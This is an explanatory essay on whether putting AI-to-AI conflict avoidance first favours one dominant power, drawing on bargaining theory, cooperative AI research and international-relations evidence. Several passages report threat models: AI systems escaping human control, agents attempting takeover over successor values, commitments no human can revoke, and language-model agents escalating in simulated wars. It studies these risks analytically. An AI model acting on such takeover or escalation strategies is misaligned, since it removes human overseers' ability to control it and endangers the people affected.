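# Whether making conflict avoidance between AI systems the priority favours one dominant power

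## What is meant by conflict between AI systems, and by one power or many?

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, regard conflict between AI systems as one of the worst dangers ahead. They imagine a future in which very capable systems bargain, compete and possibly fight, on behalf of governments and companies or for their own ends. A second debate is about how many powers that future will contain. Advanced AI may leave several governments, companies or AI systems strong enough to resist one another, or it may give one of them a lead that nobody else can contest.

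In one possible world, four powers each run their economy and army on AI of roughly equal strength. They trade and sign treaties, but any serious dispute between them could become a war that kills billions. In another, one power has outgrown the others and none of them could fight it. Someone who fears catastrophic war above all else has a reason to prefer the second world, almost regardless of which power dominates. Policy writers already treat this as a real choice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts a "Monopoly" strategy, in which one project gains sole control of advanced AI, with a "Multipolar" strategy modelled on Cold War deterrence.

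### What cooperative AI research studies

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a branch of AI research that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They list four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding the other party, communicating with it, making commitments it can believe, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems.

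In one of Dafoe and colleagues' driving examples, car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B would make room if A kept moving and did not settle in B's lane. If A cannot commit to this, B may not make room, and both lose. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a peaceful deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Dafoe and colleagues find the same problem in pandemic planning, where countries agree to share supplies and then come under great pressure to break the agreement in a crisis.

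Nothing in this programme requires machines to be kind. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, cooperative AI helps self-interested parties cooperate better while their preferences stay as they are. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the thinking people can do.)

Much of the field deals with everyday matters such as traffic, but the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, focuses on catastrophic risks. It aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomically large scale. It wrote in its review of 2025 that its research mainly concerns how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation among powerful AI systems. Taylor explains in *Measurement Research Agenda* that the organisation worries most about advanced AI systems deliberately creating suffering during a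 conflict. For instance, a system might threaten something terrible to win a concession and then carry out the threat.

There are further reasons for prioritising conflict avoidance. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the bargainers become more capable. He adds that AI systems may be able to make binding commitments, rewrite themselves and model one another in ways that people cannot, so experience with human negotiation may be a poor guide. Solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its overseers want, might not be enough to prevent conflict. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* describes how agents that faithfully serve different sides could still end up in a catastrophic war.

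The case that such wars are likely is thinner. The same piece concedes that "some very smart people disagree" about whether great intelligence would be enough to avoid conflict, then assumes the risk is high enough to deserve concern. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise assumes, without arguing for it, that expected losses are large enough to be worth study. Studying conflict also does not commit anyone to the stronger view that preventing catastrophic conflict matters more than any other goal when judging how AI systems interact. That stronger view is what makes a single dominant power look attractive.

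### Conflict as avoidable waste

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that falls off the Pareto frontier. In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' goals partly overlap and partly clash, as they do in nearly all dealings between people. An outcome is off the Pareto frontier if at least one party could do better without any other doing worse.

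For example, Clifton, following the political scientist Robert Powell, considers two countries disputing a territory worth *d* to each. The first country would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting costs each side *c*. War is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If the territory is worth 100, the first country wins 60% of the time and war costs each side 20, then on average the first country gets 40 from fighting and the second gets 20. Dividing the land 60 to 40 without fighting leaves each side better off by 20, the amount war would have cost it, so war is off the frontier, while the division is on it.

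Clifton also proposes a solution for things that cannot be divided. Suppose both countries trust the same war simulator, and the first country wins in 60% of its runs. They could run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. On average, the first country would again get 60% and the second 40%, without anyone dying.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives a simple example of how even clever parties can miss such a bargain, with disastrous results. Two AIs dispute a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each needs some time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in their demands before either learns of the other's, the demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. The problem here is that the commitments are too firm, whereas car A could not make one at all.

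The Pareto definition has two consequences that matter a good deal for the question of one power or many.

This definition of conflict does not depend on who gets what. In the territory example, every division that adds up to 100 lies on the frontier, including the one that gives the first country everything. If the second country surrenders without fighting, no conflict has occurred in this sense, however unjust the result. A world in which one power owns everything and wastes nothing would also count as free of conflict.

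The definition also depends on whose preferences count. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, separate conflict that is bad by the AIs' own preferences from conflict that is bad by ours. Two spiteful systems might each prefer hurting the other to any settlement on offer. If only their preferences counted, their war would be on the Pareto frontier, even though it would be a catastrophe for the people living through it.

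Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they use "conflict" more broadly than most writers do. Their definition covers lawsuits, warfare, overfishing and countries that undercut each other's regulations. They report an experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024) that put 15 language models in charge of a shared lake, a common pasture and a pollution problem. Even with the most advanced model, the shared resource survived in only 54% of cases. This failure of cooperation is weak evidence about whether AI systems would start wars. For the choice between one power and many, the relevant conflicts are those in which parties destroy value that an available agreement would have saved, with war and carried-out threats as the worst cases.

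Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict from two other ways groups of AI systems can fail, miscoordination and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. The researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high, so AI systems at peace with one another may still harm others.

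### Who is fighting whom

An AI agent usually acts for a principal, the person or organisation that deployed it. Agents can conflict without their principals being in conflict, and vice versa, and people who say "AI conflict" do not always make clear which kind they mean.

Two governments might decide to go to war and use AI to plan and fight it. Clifton stresses that people with narrow but powerful tools could cause such catastrophic failures without any independent AI agents. AI agents might instead escalate a dispute faster than their principals can follow and start a war that neither side wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a conflict unendorsed if none of the human principals would, after proper reflection, approve the decisions that led to it. Its technical work focuses on unendorsed conflict and leaves aside leaders who knowingly order an unjustified war. AI systems might also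 escape human control and fight for their own goals.

Evidence on how AI agents behave in military roles comes mostly from simulations. Hammond and colleagues describe one by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which AI agents ran eight imaginary nations. All five language models tested escalated in some form, even though peaceful options were available. The result points to a risk, but it doesn't reliably predict how current agents would act in a real conflict, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2024 and a simulated war has no real casualties to deter the players.

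The meaning of "many" also depends on the level of analysis. The relevant disputes in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* include algorithmic trading, litigation, diplomacy between national AGI projects and negotiations over the settlement of space. A single dominant government would end the diplomacy between rival national projects, but it could still govern millions of AI agents that trade and litigate for different clients.

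### One power or many

A unipolar outcome is a world in which one actor, human or AI, holds so much power that no rival can resist it. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold enough power to resist one another. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead count superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human actor, because they expect such systems to shape the future almost by themselves. They also identify long-running warfare, with humanity as a bystander, as a danger peculiar to multipolar outcomes. Counting actors of any kind is more useful where governments and companies may stay in control of their AI systems.

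A dominant actor, or hegemon, is stronger than every rival and every likely coalition of rivals. A hegemon could expect to win any war and still avoid one, because the losing side might destroy the hegemon's cities first. Rivals with that ability can still resist the hegemon, so dominance alone does not make the world fully unipolar.

A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, would close that gap. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as one depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition, on which the holder can get its way across all levers of power and keep that position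 indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), such a lead would let its holder shut down every other AI programme by force and make its own dominance permanent.

### One agency need not be one ruler

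The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

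Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine, which might do little more than guarantee security and stay almost invisible in daily life. If all advanced cultures came to accept basically the same values, those values and the people who hold them would also make up an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could do the same if it told its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it, and could check who else did, it would be in the holdouts' interest to join.

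Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It can contain many different independent agents with separate aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants may decide what it does. All forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as avoiding an arms race. The form still matters, because a world under a shared moral code would have this ability without a ruler, while a world dictatorship would also bring the dangers people fear from a dictator.

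Because the concept of a singleton is so broad, it is hard to say where a well-enforced agreement between several powers ends and a singleton begins. Bostrom's two conditions help somewhat. A treaty that only limits weapons falls short of them because it leaves taxation and territory to its members. A union that also settled those matters, and that no member could leave or defy, would qualify even if its members had joined as equals. Several powers could thus become a singleton by consent, without any of them ever having held a decisive strategic advantage.

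### Three separate questions

Whether dominance reduces conflict is a causal question, and theories of bargaining and the history of great powers both bear on it. The answer may differ for a hegemon whose rivals can still retaliate and for a singleton that has no rivals.

Someone could be convinced that a single power would end war and still reject it because of the dangers involved. One is transition risk, the chance of war or disaster while one actor is trying to become dominant. Rivals might, for example, start a preventive war, attacking now because they expect to be weaker later. Two other dangers come after the transition. Power concentration means that control over the future passes to a small group that others cannot check or remove, and lock-in means that a regime or a set of values has become practically impossible to change. A bad singleton could involve both.

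Whether research on reducing AI conflict pushes the world towards a dominant power is a separate question from what the researchers intend. Clifton remarked that a unipolar outcome looks preferable at first sight if cooperation failures are the concern, though he doubted that the matter was so simple. A researcher can prefer a unipolar outcome and still spend a career on tools that suit a world of several powers. The trusted war simulator, for example, is useful only to parties that still have an opponent.

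## Why would a single dominant actor mean less conflict?

War takes at least two sides, so a power that nobody can resist has no one left to fight. Political scientists also have a fairly precise account of why wars happen, and most of the causes in it depend on rivals with no authority above them. The more serious case for dominance is that it would remove those causes.

### Why war is a puzzle

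Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that wars are costly but happen anyway. Since a settlement would save both sides the cost of fighting, an explanation of war has to show what kept them from reaching one, not just that one side thought fighting worthwhile.

Fearon's model treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 0.1 whatever the outcome. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. So A should accept any peaceful share above 0.5, and B should accept any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than by fighting.

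These numbers are only an illustration. In general, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are each side's losses from fighting. Its width is the sum of those losses, here 0.2. If AI-run forces meant that the people who order a war suffered almost no losses, the range would shrink towards nothing, though some peaceful deal would still exist.

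The result assumes that both parties know there is one true probability of victory, even if they are unsure what it is. It also assumes that neither would rather gamble than take a sure share of the same average value, and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon also set aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burden, although he thought the second kind very important in practice.

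### When the parties disagree about the odds

Rational parties may still fight because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. If A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.7 chance, A wants at least 0.5 and B at least 0.6, so no split of the prize satisfies both. With these costs, the room for a deal disappears once the two estimates add up to 1.2 or more.

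A and B could tell each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to bluff. Suppose B does not know whether A is ordinary, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.8 chance. An ordinary A would settle for a 0.5 share, while a strong A would hold out for 0.7. If A says it is strong, B learns nothing, because an ordinary A would say the same to get the extra 0.2.

If B thinks there is one chance in four that A is strong, an offer of 0.7 guarantees peace and leaves B with 0.3. An offer of 0.5 leaves B with 0.5 if A is ordinary but leads to a war worth 0.1 to B if A is strong, which averages 0.4. B does better on average with the lower offer, even though it carries a 25% risk of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a bigger offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the side that makes it.

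AI could make the odds of victory harder to judge. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that nobody knows how to turn a system's test score into a chance of winning, and that AI systems often behave unpredictably in conditions their developers didn't test. He is writing about a war between AI systems and people, but two governments that both relied on AI would face the same difficulties.

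A large enough lead makes these errors matter less. If A's true chance of winning is 0.99 and B thinks it is 0.95, they disagree by only 0.04, well below the 0.2 that war would cost them. But willingness to fight is harder to judge than strength, and Fearon also counts it as private information. In his model, costs are relative to what is at stake, so a people defending its home may act as if its costs were low. A hegemon could misjudge that willingness and end up at war even though it was sure to win.

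### When nobody can enforce the deal

Parties who agree about the odds may still face a commitment problem. Writers on international politics often blame war on anarchy, the lack of any authority above states that can police agreements. Fearon thought this incomplete, since anarchy alone doesn't explain why two states would choose a damaging fight over a deal. Anarchy matters when one of them would gain by breaking the deal.

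An advantage in striking first creates such a temptation. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks by surprise and 0.45 if B does. With the same costs as before, a surprise attack is worth 0.65 to A and 0.45 to B. No division of the prize gives both that much, so whatever they agree, at least one will be tempted to attack. Both would still prefer a reliable 60–40 split to the war they would get if neither achieved surprise.

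Some deals are also hard to sustain because they change which side is stronger. One of Powell's examples is the Golan Heights, the high ground at stake in the Six-Day War of 1967. A side that concedes such territory is weaker in the next dispute. Goldstein expects a similar problem if people and AI systems ever bargain over whether the systems may improve themselves, or whether people keep an off-switch. Any compromise would shift power, and the side that lost power would have reason to fear the next round of bargaining. A similar fear drives preventive war. Powell traces all these cases to large, rapid shifts in power between parties who cannot commit to keeping an agreement.

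Powell also thinks that ignorance of the enemy explains too little. If it were the main cause of war, wars should end soon after the fighting showed each side what the other could do. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, long enough for the fighters to know each other well. In the months before September 1939, Britain moved closer to war as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If Powell is right, better intelligence and more openness would not prevent some wars, because the parties need someone to enforce their agreements.

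A dominant actor could deter violence between weaker parties, much as the government of a well-ordered state deters people from settling disputes by organised violence. It could punish surprise attacks among weaker governments, companies and AI systems, and make a party that has grown stronger keep the promises it made when it was weak. Nobody would enforce the dominant actor's own promises, which is a serious problem for the weaker parties but need not start a war, because fighting would usually leave them with even less.

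Dominance might also end the spending needed to maintain an armed peace. Powell notes that a state may choose war if deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose A's peaceful share is 0.6, but guarding it uses up 0.15 of the prize. Peace is then worth 0.45 to A, less than the 0.5 it would get from a war that removed the need for guards. Both sides could save by disarming together, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

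### When the prize cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to allow only one winner. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of having the candidates take turns. He still found such disputes a less convincing explanation of war than the other two he considered, because parties can usually add money or concessions on other matters, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts.

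Powell went further and denied that indivisible stakes are a separate cause of war. Both sides would do better drawing lots, with the odds set by each side's chance of winning a war, than fighting, just as they would using the trusted war simulator. But the loser may refuse to hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which arbitration would be cheaper than a trial for both sides but is of little use unless it is binding.

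This strengthens the case for dominance. If indivisible prizes cause wars only because nobody can enforce the result of a draw, then an actor strong enough to enforce it can prevent those wars in the same way it prevents surprise attacks.

### Commitment races

The problem so far has been that parties cannot commit firmly enough. AI systems may have the opposite problem, because a program that can rewrite its own code could commit itself to a threat more firmly than any person can.

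The game of Chicken shows how two rivals can end up in a conflict neither wants. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Clifton's version, nobody loses anything if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 10. When neither can commit in advance, in one equilibrium each goes straight a tenth of the time, so they crash on average once in a hundred games. But a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then choose between losing 1 and losing 10. Both drivers want to do this first, and if they do it at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

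Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences will want to make such commitments as soon as possible, and that making them too soon can lead to disaster. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. Years later they meet, and neither can back out of a war.

Human overseers may not be much of a safeguard. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments are believable only if no human can cancel them, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI. Making commitments revocable is not enough either. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* considers an AI that would drop its demand if it found that the other side had made an incompatible one. A rival that knew this would demand more, so the AI may keep its commitment unconditional.

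Sceptics reply that a sensible agent wouldn't reward an opponent for committing early to an unfair demand. If someone demands 6 out of 10 when 5 would be fair, the other side can accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The demander then expects a little less than 5 on average and gains nothing from the demand. This is a good answer when both sides agree on what is fair. When they disagree, they end up with nothing about one time in six, and each thinks the other is being unfair.

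A power with no rivals has nobody to race against. A hegemon is less safe if its rivals can still hurt it, because even a weak government could gain bargaining power by binding itself to set off a doomsday weapon. Clifton points out that a country that watches another closely would probably detect such a device during construction, and a hegemon may be well placed to watch everyone. He adds that openness can also encourage threats, because a government has less reason to bind itself to a threat if its opponent cannot see that it has done so.

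### Clifton's cautious version

Clifton drew the conclusion himself, with reservations, in section 2.1 of his 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote that, for someone who wants to reduce cooperation failures, a unipolar outcome is "prima facie preferable" to one in which power is spread out, because a single dominant actor makes conflict less likely. He limited the claim to the time "after that actor has achieved dominance", so it does not cover how violent the rise to dominance would be.

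Clifton's doubts drew on a literature in international relations, going back to the 1960s, on which distributions of power are safest. He asked which distribution carries the least risk of catastrophic cooperation failure, all things considered, and whether AI will advance in sudden jumps, which might make a single winner more likely. He also asked how policy could promote either outcome, if there were good reason to, without severe side effects such as feeding an arms race. He left these questions open and did not recommend that anyone try to create a dominant power.

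### What else a single power could coordinate

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve other problems besides war, including some that may be unsolvable for a world with many independent agencies at the top. Arms races are the clearest example, and he notes that they are costly even when they do not end in war. Another is a race to colonise space that would use up the resources everyone hoped to share, which a model by Robin Hanson predicts will happen without a singleton. Bostrom also worries that competition could push the evolution of future populations in directions nobody wants, which a singleton could counter by changing which traits succeed.

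Bostrom's remaining example fits less well with the others. He wants to avoid extreme inequality, as when one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or seize their resources. But he acknowledges that a singleton might also form in this way. He answers that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. His list is therefore a better argument for a singleton that people set up early and by agreement than for one that emerges when somebody wins the race. He also limits the argument to singletons "of a good type".

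### Why some people put conflict above every other danger

Avoiding war is a strong reason to want a dominant power only if war is bad enough to outweigh the harms of dominance. Part of the argument that it is comes from work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) cites estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in misery, their total suffering would far exceed the suffering from every atrocity in history.

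Many moral views, including the view that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, imply that an s-risk could leave a future worse than the empty one that would follow human extinction. People who hold such views have reason to worry about conflict, because it might lead a powerful agent to cause suffering on purpose. Most goals give an AI no special reason to want anyone to suffer, but an AI whose rival cares about suffering can gain by threatening to create it. Sotala and Gloor warn that even an AI whose fallback goal was to reduce suffering could attract such threats from other superintelligences.

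The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose main concern is suffering of this kind, says the case for preventing catastrophic conflict is clearer for people who prioritise reducing suffering than for others who care about the long-term future. The others still have reason to care, since a great war could cause extinction or waste resources that civilisation needs.

Sotala and Gloor write that a superintelligence could prevent almost any outcome, including suffering that arises without a war, if it established itself as a singleton (a single dominant actor). Following Bostrom, they imagine an economy of digital minds in which anxious, unhappy workers turn out to be the most productive. Competition would then favour misery, and no firm or government could stop it alone without falling behind its competitors.

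But extortion is only one of the routes to an s-risk they describe, and several others could happen without a rival. A superintelligence that did not care about suffering might build vast numbers of worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. It might also run simulations full of conscious beings and then delete them. A superintelligence with almost the right values might cause a worse outcome than one with completely alien values, because a small flaw could turn its utopia into something horrible.

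Sotala and Gloor also discuss Carl Shulman's argument that even a weak bias towards kindness could lead civilisations to create more happiness than suffering. A singleton without compassion could prevent that happiness from existing. The s-risk case therefore favours dominance by an actor that cares about suffering, but counts heavily against one that does not.

### When zero conflict is too easy

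If conflict means avoidable waste, a single actor minimises it perfectly, whatever that actor is like. In the worked example, a war between A and B destroys 0.2 of value. A score that counts only such losses is the same for a 60–40 split as for a world in which A holds the whole prize and B no longer exists.

Over a long enough period, such a score even favours getting rid of B. Suppose two rivals who coexist would fight one great war per century on average. Over ten thousand years they would fight about a hundred, while a single war now that wiped out one of them would count as one. The figures are invented, but any steady risk of war leads to the same conclusion if the future is long enough and the score leaves out the loss of the side that disappears.

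The number of conflicts can fall to zero even if B survives. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and its cost of fighting falls to 0.001, while B's cost stays at 0.1. Fighting is now worth 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09 to B, which is worse than the 0 it gets by handing over everything, so B gives in and there is no war. Goldstein excludes such lopsided cases from his analysis. He notes that the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, so people who step on ant-hills are not bargaining with the ants. A strong actor that enjoyed hurting others could do so freely in this world, and nobody would be able to turn it into a conflict.

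No researcher discussed here proposes judging the future by such a crude count. Clifton treats coercion as a cooperation failure in its own right, so the threats that made B submit would count against A, although there would be no further failures to count once B was gone. Eliminating B would fail the stricter test in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on safe Pareto improvements, under which a new way of bargaining is an improvement only if it leaves all agents better off than their original strategies would have.

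Someone who holds that preventing war overrides everything else, without saying what else matters, risks relying on a crude count of conflicts. A more careful count must also give some weight to what the subdued side loses. Dominance is then not automatically the better outcome, and whether it is better depends on how the dominant actor would treat everyone else.

### Could a dominant AI split into factions?

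The argument holds only if the dominant actor stays united. A singleton that fell into civil war would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but the definition is little help in predicting how long a real hegemon would stay united. Goldstein points out that civil wars account for most wars and most war casualties today. In Powell's figures, wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, while more than half of the civil wars he counts lasted at least five years.

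Powell's explanation also applies within a state. If power shifts between two factions and neither can commit to a future division of the state's wealth, the faction losing power has a reason to fight now. Fearon's basic model leaves this out because it treats each side as a single decision-maker.

An AI might be less likely than a government to split into factions. It could run as thousands of copies, and copies that all want the same state of the world have nothing to fight over. But if each copy wanted its own survival, or more computing power for itself, the copies would be rivals from the start. Copies could also diverge as they learned different things or took on different jobs. Dominant human leaders who relied on many AI agents would have to worry about splits among their followers too.

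Conflict could also arise when AI systems design their successors. The Center on Long-Term Risk has warned that even well-aligned early systems will face a bargaining problem at that point. Its more recent agenda gives the example of two agents that negotiate over which values to build into a successor and will each attempt a takeover if the talks fail. A lone AI with settled goals could avoid this problem, but a dominant power that began as a coalition might have to renegotiate with every new generation of AI.

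Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind-control technologies could make a singleton permanently stable, while wider use of cryptography could make centrally controlled singletons harder to form. A dominant AI might be able to inspect its copies' code more easily than a dictator can read people's minds. Still, to keep the peace, the copies would need to know one another's intentions and have agreements that held, just as rival powers do. The dominant AI's advantage is a centre that can enforce those agreements as long as it is stronger than any faction that might break away.

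## Has one dominant power meant peace in world politics?

Wars between states are the best available evidence on whether dominance brings peace, since records of who fought whom go back centuries. But the evidence is limited, because no state has ever ruled the whole world, and only the United States, after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, has clearly outmatched every other state.

### Hobbes and Kant on a ruler for everyone

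The classic argument for concentrating power comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651), "Where there is no common power, there is no law." He argued that people without a ruler live in a war of everyone against everyone, because each must expect an attack even when nobody is fighting. Even the strongest are not safe, since the weakest can kill them by stealth or with the help of allies. His solution to what is now called a commitment problem was for everyone to submit to one sovereign who could punish those who broke the peace.

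Hobbes had just watched a civil war end in the execution of the English king and a republic that depended on Oliver Cromwell's army. He thought even a harsh sovereign did less harm than such a war, but he wrote long before modern governments killed millions of their own people.

Hobbes did not extend his argument for a sovereign to the world as a whole. He wrote that kings also face one another armed and suspicious, like gladiators, but he thought this much less miserable than anarchy among individuals, because subjects can work and trade behind their king's defences. This reasoning is weaker if a war between rulers could kill most of their subjects.

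The German philosopher Immanuel Kant rejected the idea of one ruler for the whole world in passages that appear in *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state*. Writing in 1795, he conceded that separate states live in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them, but he still preferred this to a single power outgrowing the rest and becoming a universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so the monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

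Kant's last step is a prediction about peace as well as a complaint about tyranny. If he was right, a world monarchy would not even keep the order that Hobbes wanted from a sovereign. But Kant had no example of a world monarchy, and his prediction depends on rulers having trouble enforcing their will at a distance. In the *First Supplement* to the same essay, he hoped instead that nature would use people's discord to bring them into harmony. Languages and religions would keep nations separate, and trade would give them reasons not to fight.

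### Two great powers or many?

During the Cold War, political scientists argued about whether two great powers or several made war less likely. Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), expected war to become rarer as the number of great powers rose, for two reasons. First, disputes among several powers tend to cut across each other. Two states that quarrel over a border may need each other's help over trade, so neither becomes a permanent enemy. Second, in a world of five equal powers, each can give any one of the others only about a quarter of its attention, which slows arms races.

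Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in the same year, in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*. The United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, so neither dared to attack. Each could also do without its allies and could therefore restrain them, as the Americans did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz thought leaders with more rivals to watch were more likely to misjudge one. Waltz (2000) still argued that rivalry among many powers involves more uncertainty about who is stronger.

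Neither side's conclusion applies easily to a world with one dominant power. Deutsch and Singer defined a stable system partly as one in which no single nation becomes dominant, so by their definition even peaceful dominance is unstable. Waltz originally used "stability" to mean both that a system lasts and that it stays peaceful, and later admitted that he had confused the two.

In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Wayman suggested that both sides could be right because they were describing different things. Military and economic strength may be concentrated in two states while alliances stay loose, or spread among many states that have formed two hostile blocs. Wayman tested this on wars among the major powers from 1815 to 1965. He counted power as concentrated in years when the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities.

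Three-quarters of the wars that broke out when power was more evenly spread were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that broke out when it was concentrated were small. Wars were not clearly rarer when power was concentrated, since the years of evenly spread power made up 34% of the period and had 27% of the wars. Wayman explains the larger wars by arguing that a power that cannot defend itself alone gets dragged into its allies' quarrels, as Germany was by Austria-Hungary in 1914. A hegemon needs allies even less than a superpower does, so the same reasoning suggests that one dominant power would also keep small wars from spreading.

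The evidence on alliances is weaker. In the twentieth century, looser blocs tended to precede less war, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but in the nineteenth they tended to precede more war. Wayman warned that none of his correlations explained more than half of the variation in war.

### American dominance after the Cold War

Most scholars in the 1990s expected other great powers to catch up with the United States soon. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance would be lasting and peaceful. With only one of the two great powers left, he argued, the oldest causes of major war were gone, namely rivalry over who leads and the scramble among major powers to balance one another. No other state could hope to gain by fighting the United States, and few would want to provoke it. Smaller disputes were also less likely to escalate, because everyone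 knew that the side the United States joined would win. He thought the main threat to this peace was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

Political scientists call this world unipolar, but they use the word more loosely than most writers on AI do. The United States was only a hegemon, because Russia and China could still destroy American cities.

The political scientist Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), accepted that two great powers cannot fight when only one exists, but he thought dominance shifted war to conflicts involving small states. When there are several great powers, a threatened small state can look for a powerful protector, and attacking it may start a much larger war. When there is only one, the small states that oppose it have nobody to turn to.

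How war might start depends on how the dominant state behaves. If it only defends the existing order, some small states still build up their weapons because they cannot be certain it will remain satisfied. Others try small changes to see what it will tolerate. Either response can provoke it into war. If it sets out to remake the order, as the United States did when it toppled the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, it fights the states that resist. If it withdraws, other states may fight among themselves.

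On the first of these paths, a dominant actor's broken promises could lead to war even if the weak have too much to lose by starting one. In Monteiro's account, war can start when the weak arm themselves because they do not trust the strong, and the strong attack to stop them.

Monteiro supported his case with a count of wars between states. A "great-power year" is one great power existing for one year, so 1900, when there were eight great powers, adds eight to the total. The last line below shows his number of wars divided by calendar years instead.

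| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The count of 13 years is correct on Monteiro's terms. The United States fought over Kuwait in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999, and in Afghanistan from 2001 to the end of the period, and the Iraq war overlapped with the one in Afghanistan. The comparison with earlier periods is less sound. Monteiro presents 4.2% and 18.2% as the yearly chance that a war involving a great power would break out, but he divided by great-power years, which spreads each war in the earlier period across six powers on average. Per calendar year, such wars began less often under American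 dominance than among several great powers, though more often than during the Cold War. His figures show that the United States was at war far more of the time than the average great power before it.

Most of those years also come from two long occupations. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that Monteiro's measure was a roundabout way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". Both invasions quickly became fights against insurgents in countries whose new governments had accepted American help, and these fights caused well over 90% of the casualties and costs of America's wars since 1990. If only the first year of each of the four wars counted, the United States would have been at war for 4 of 22 years, or 18%, the same share as the great powers before 1945.

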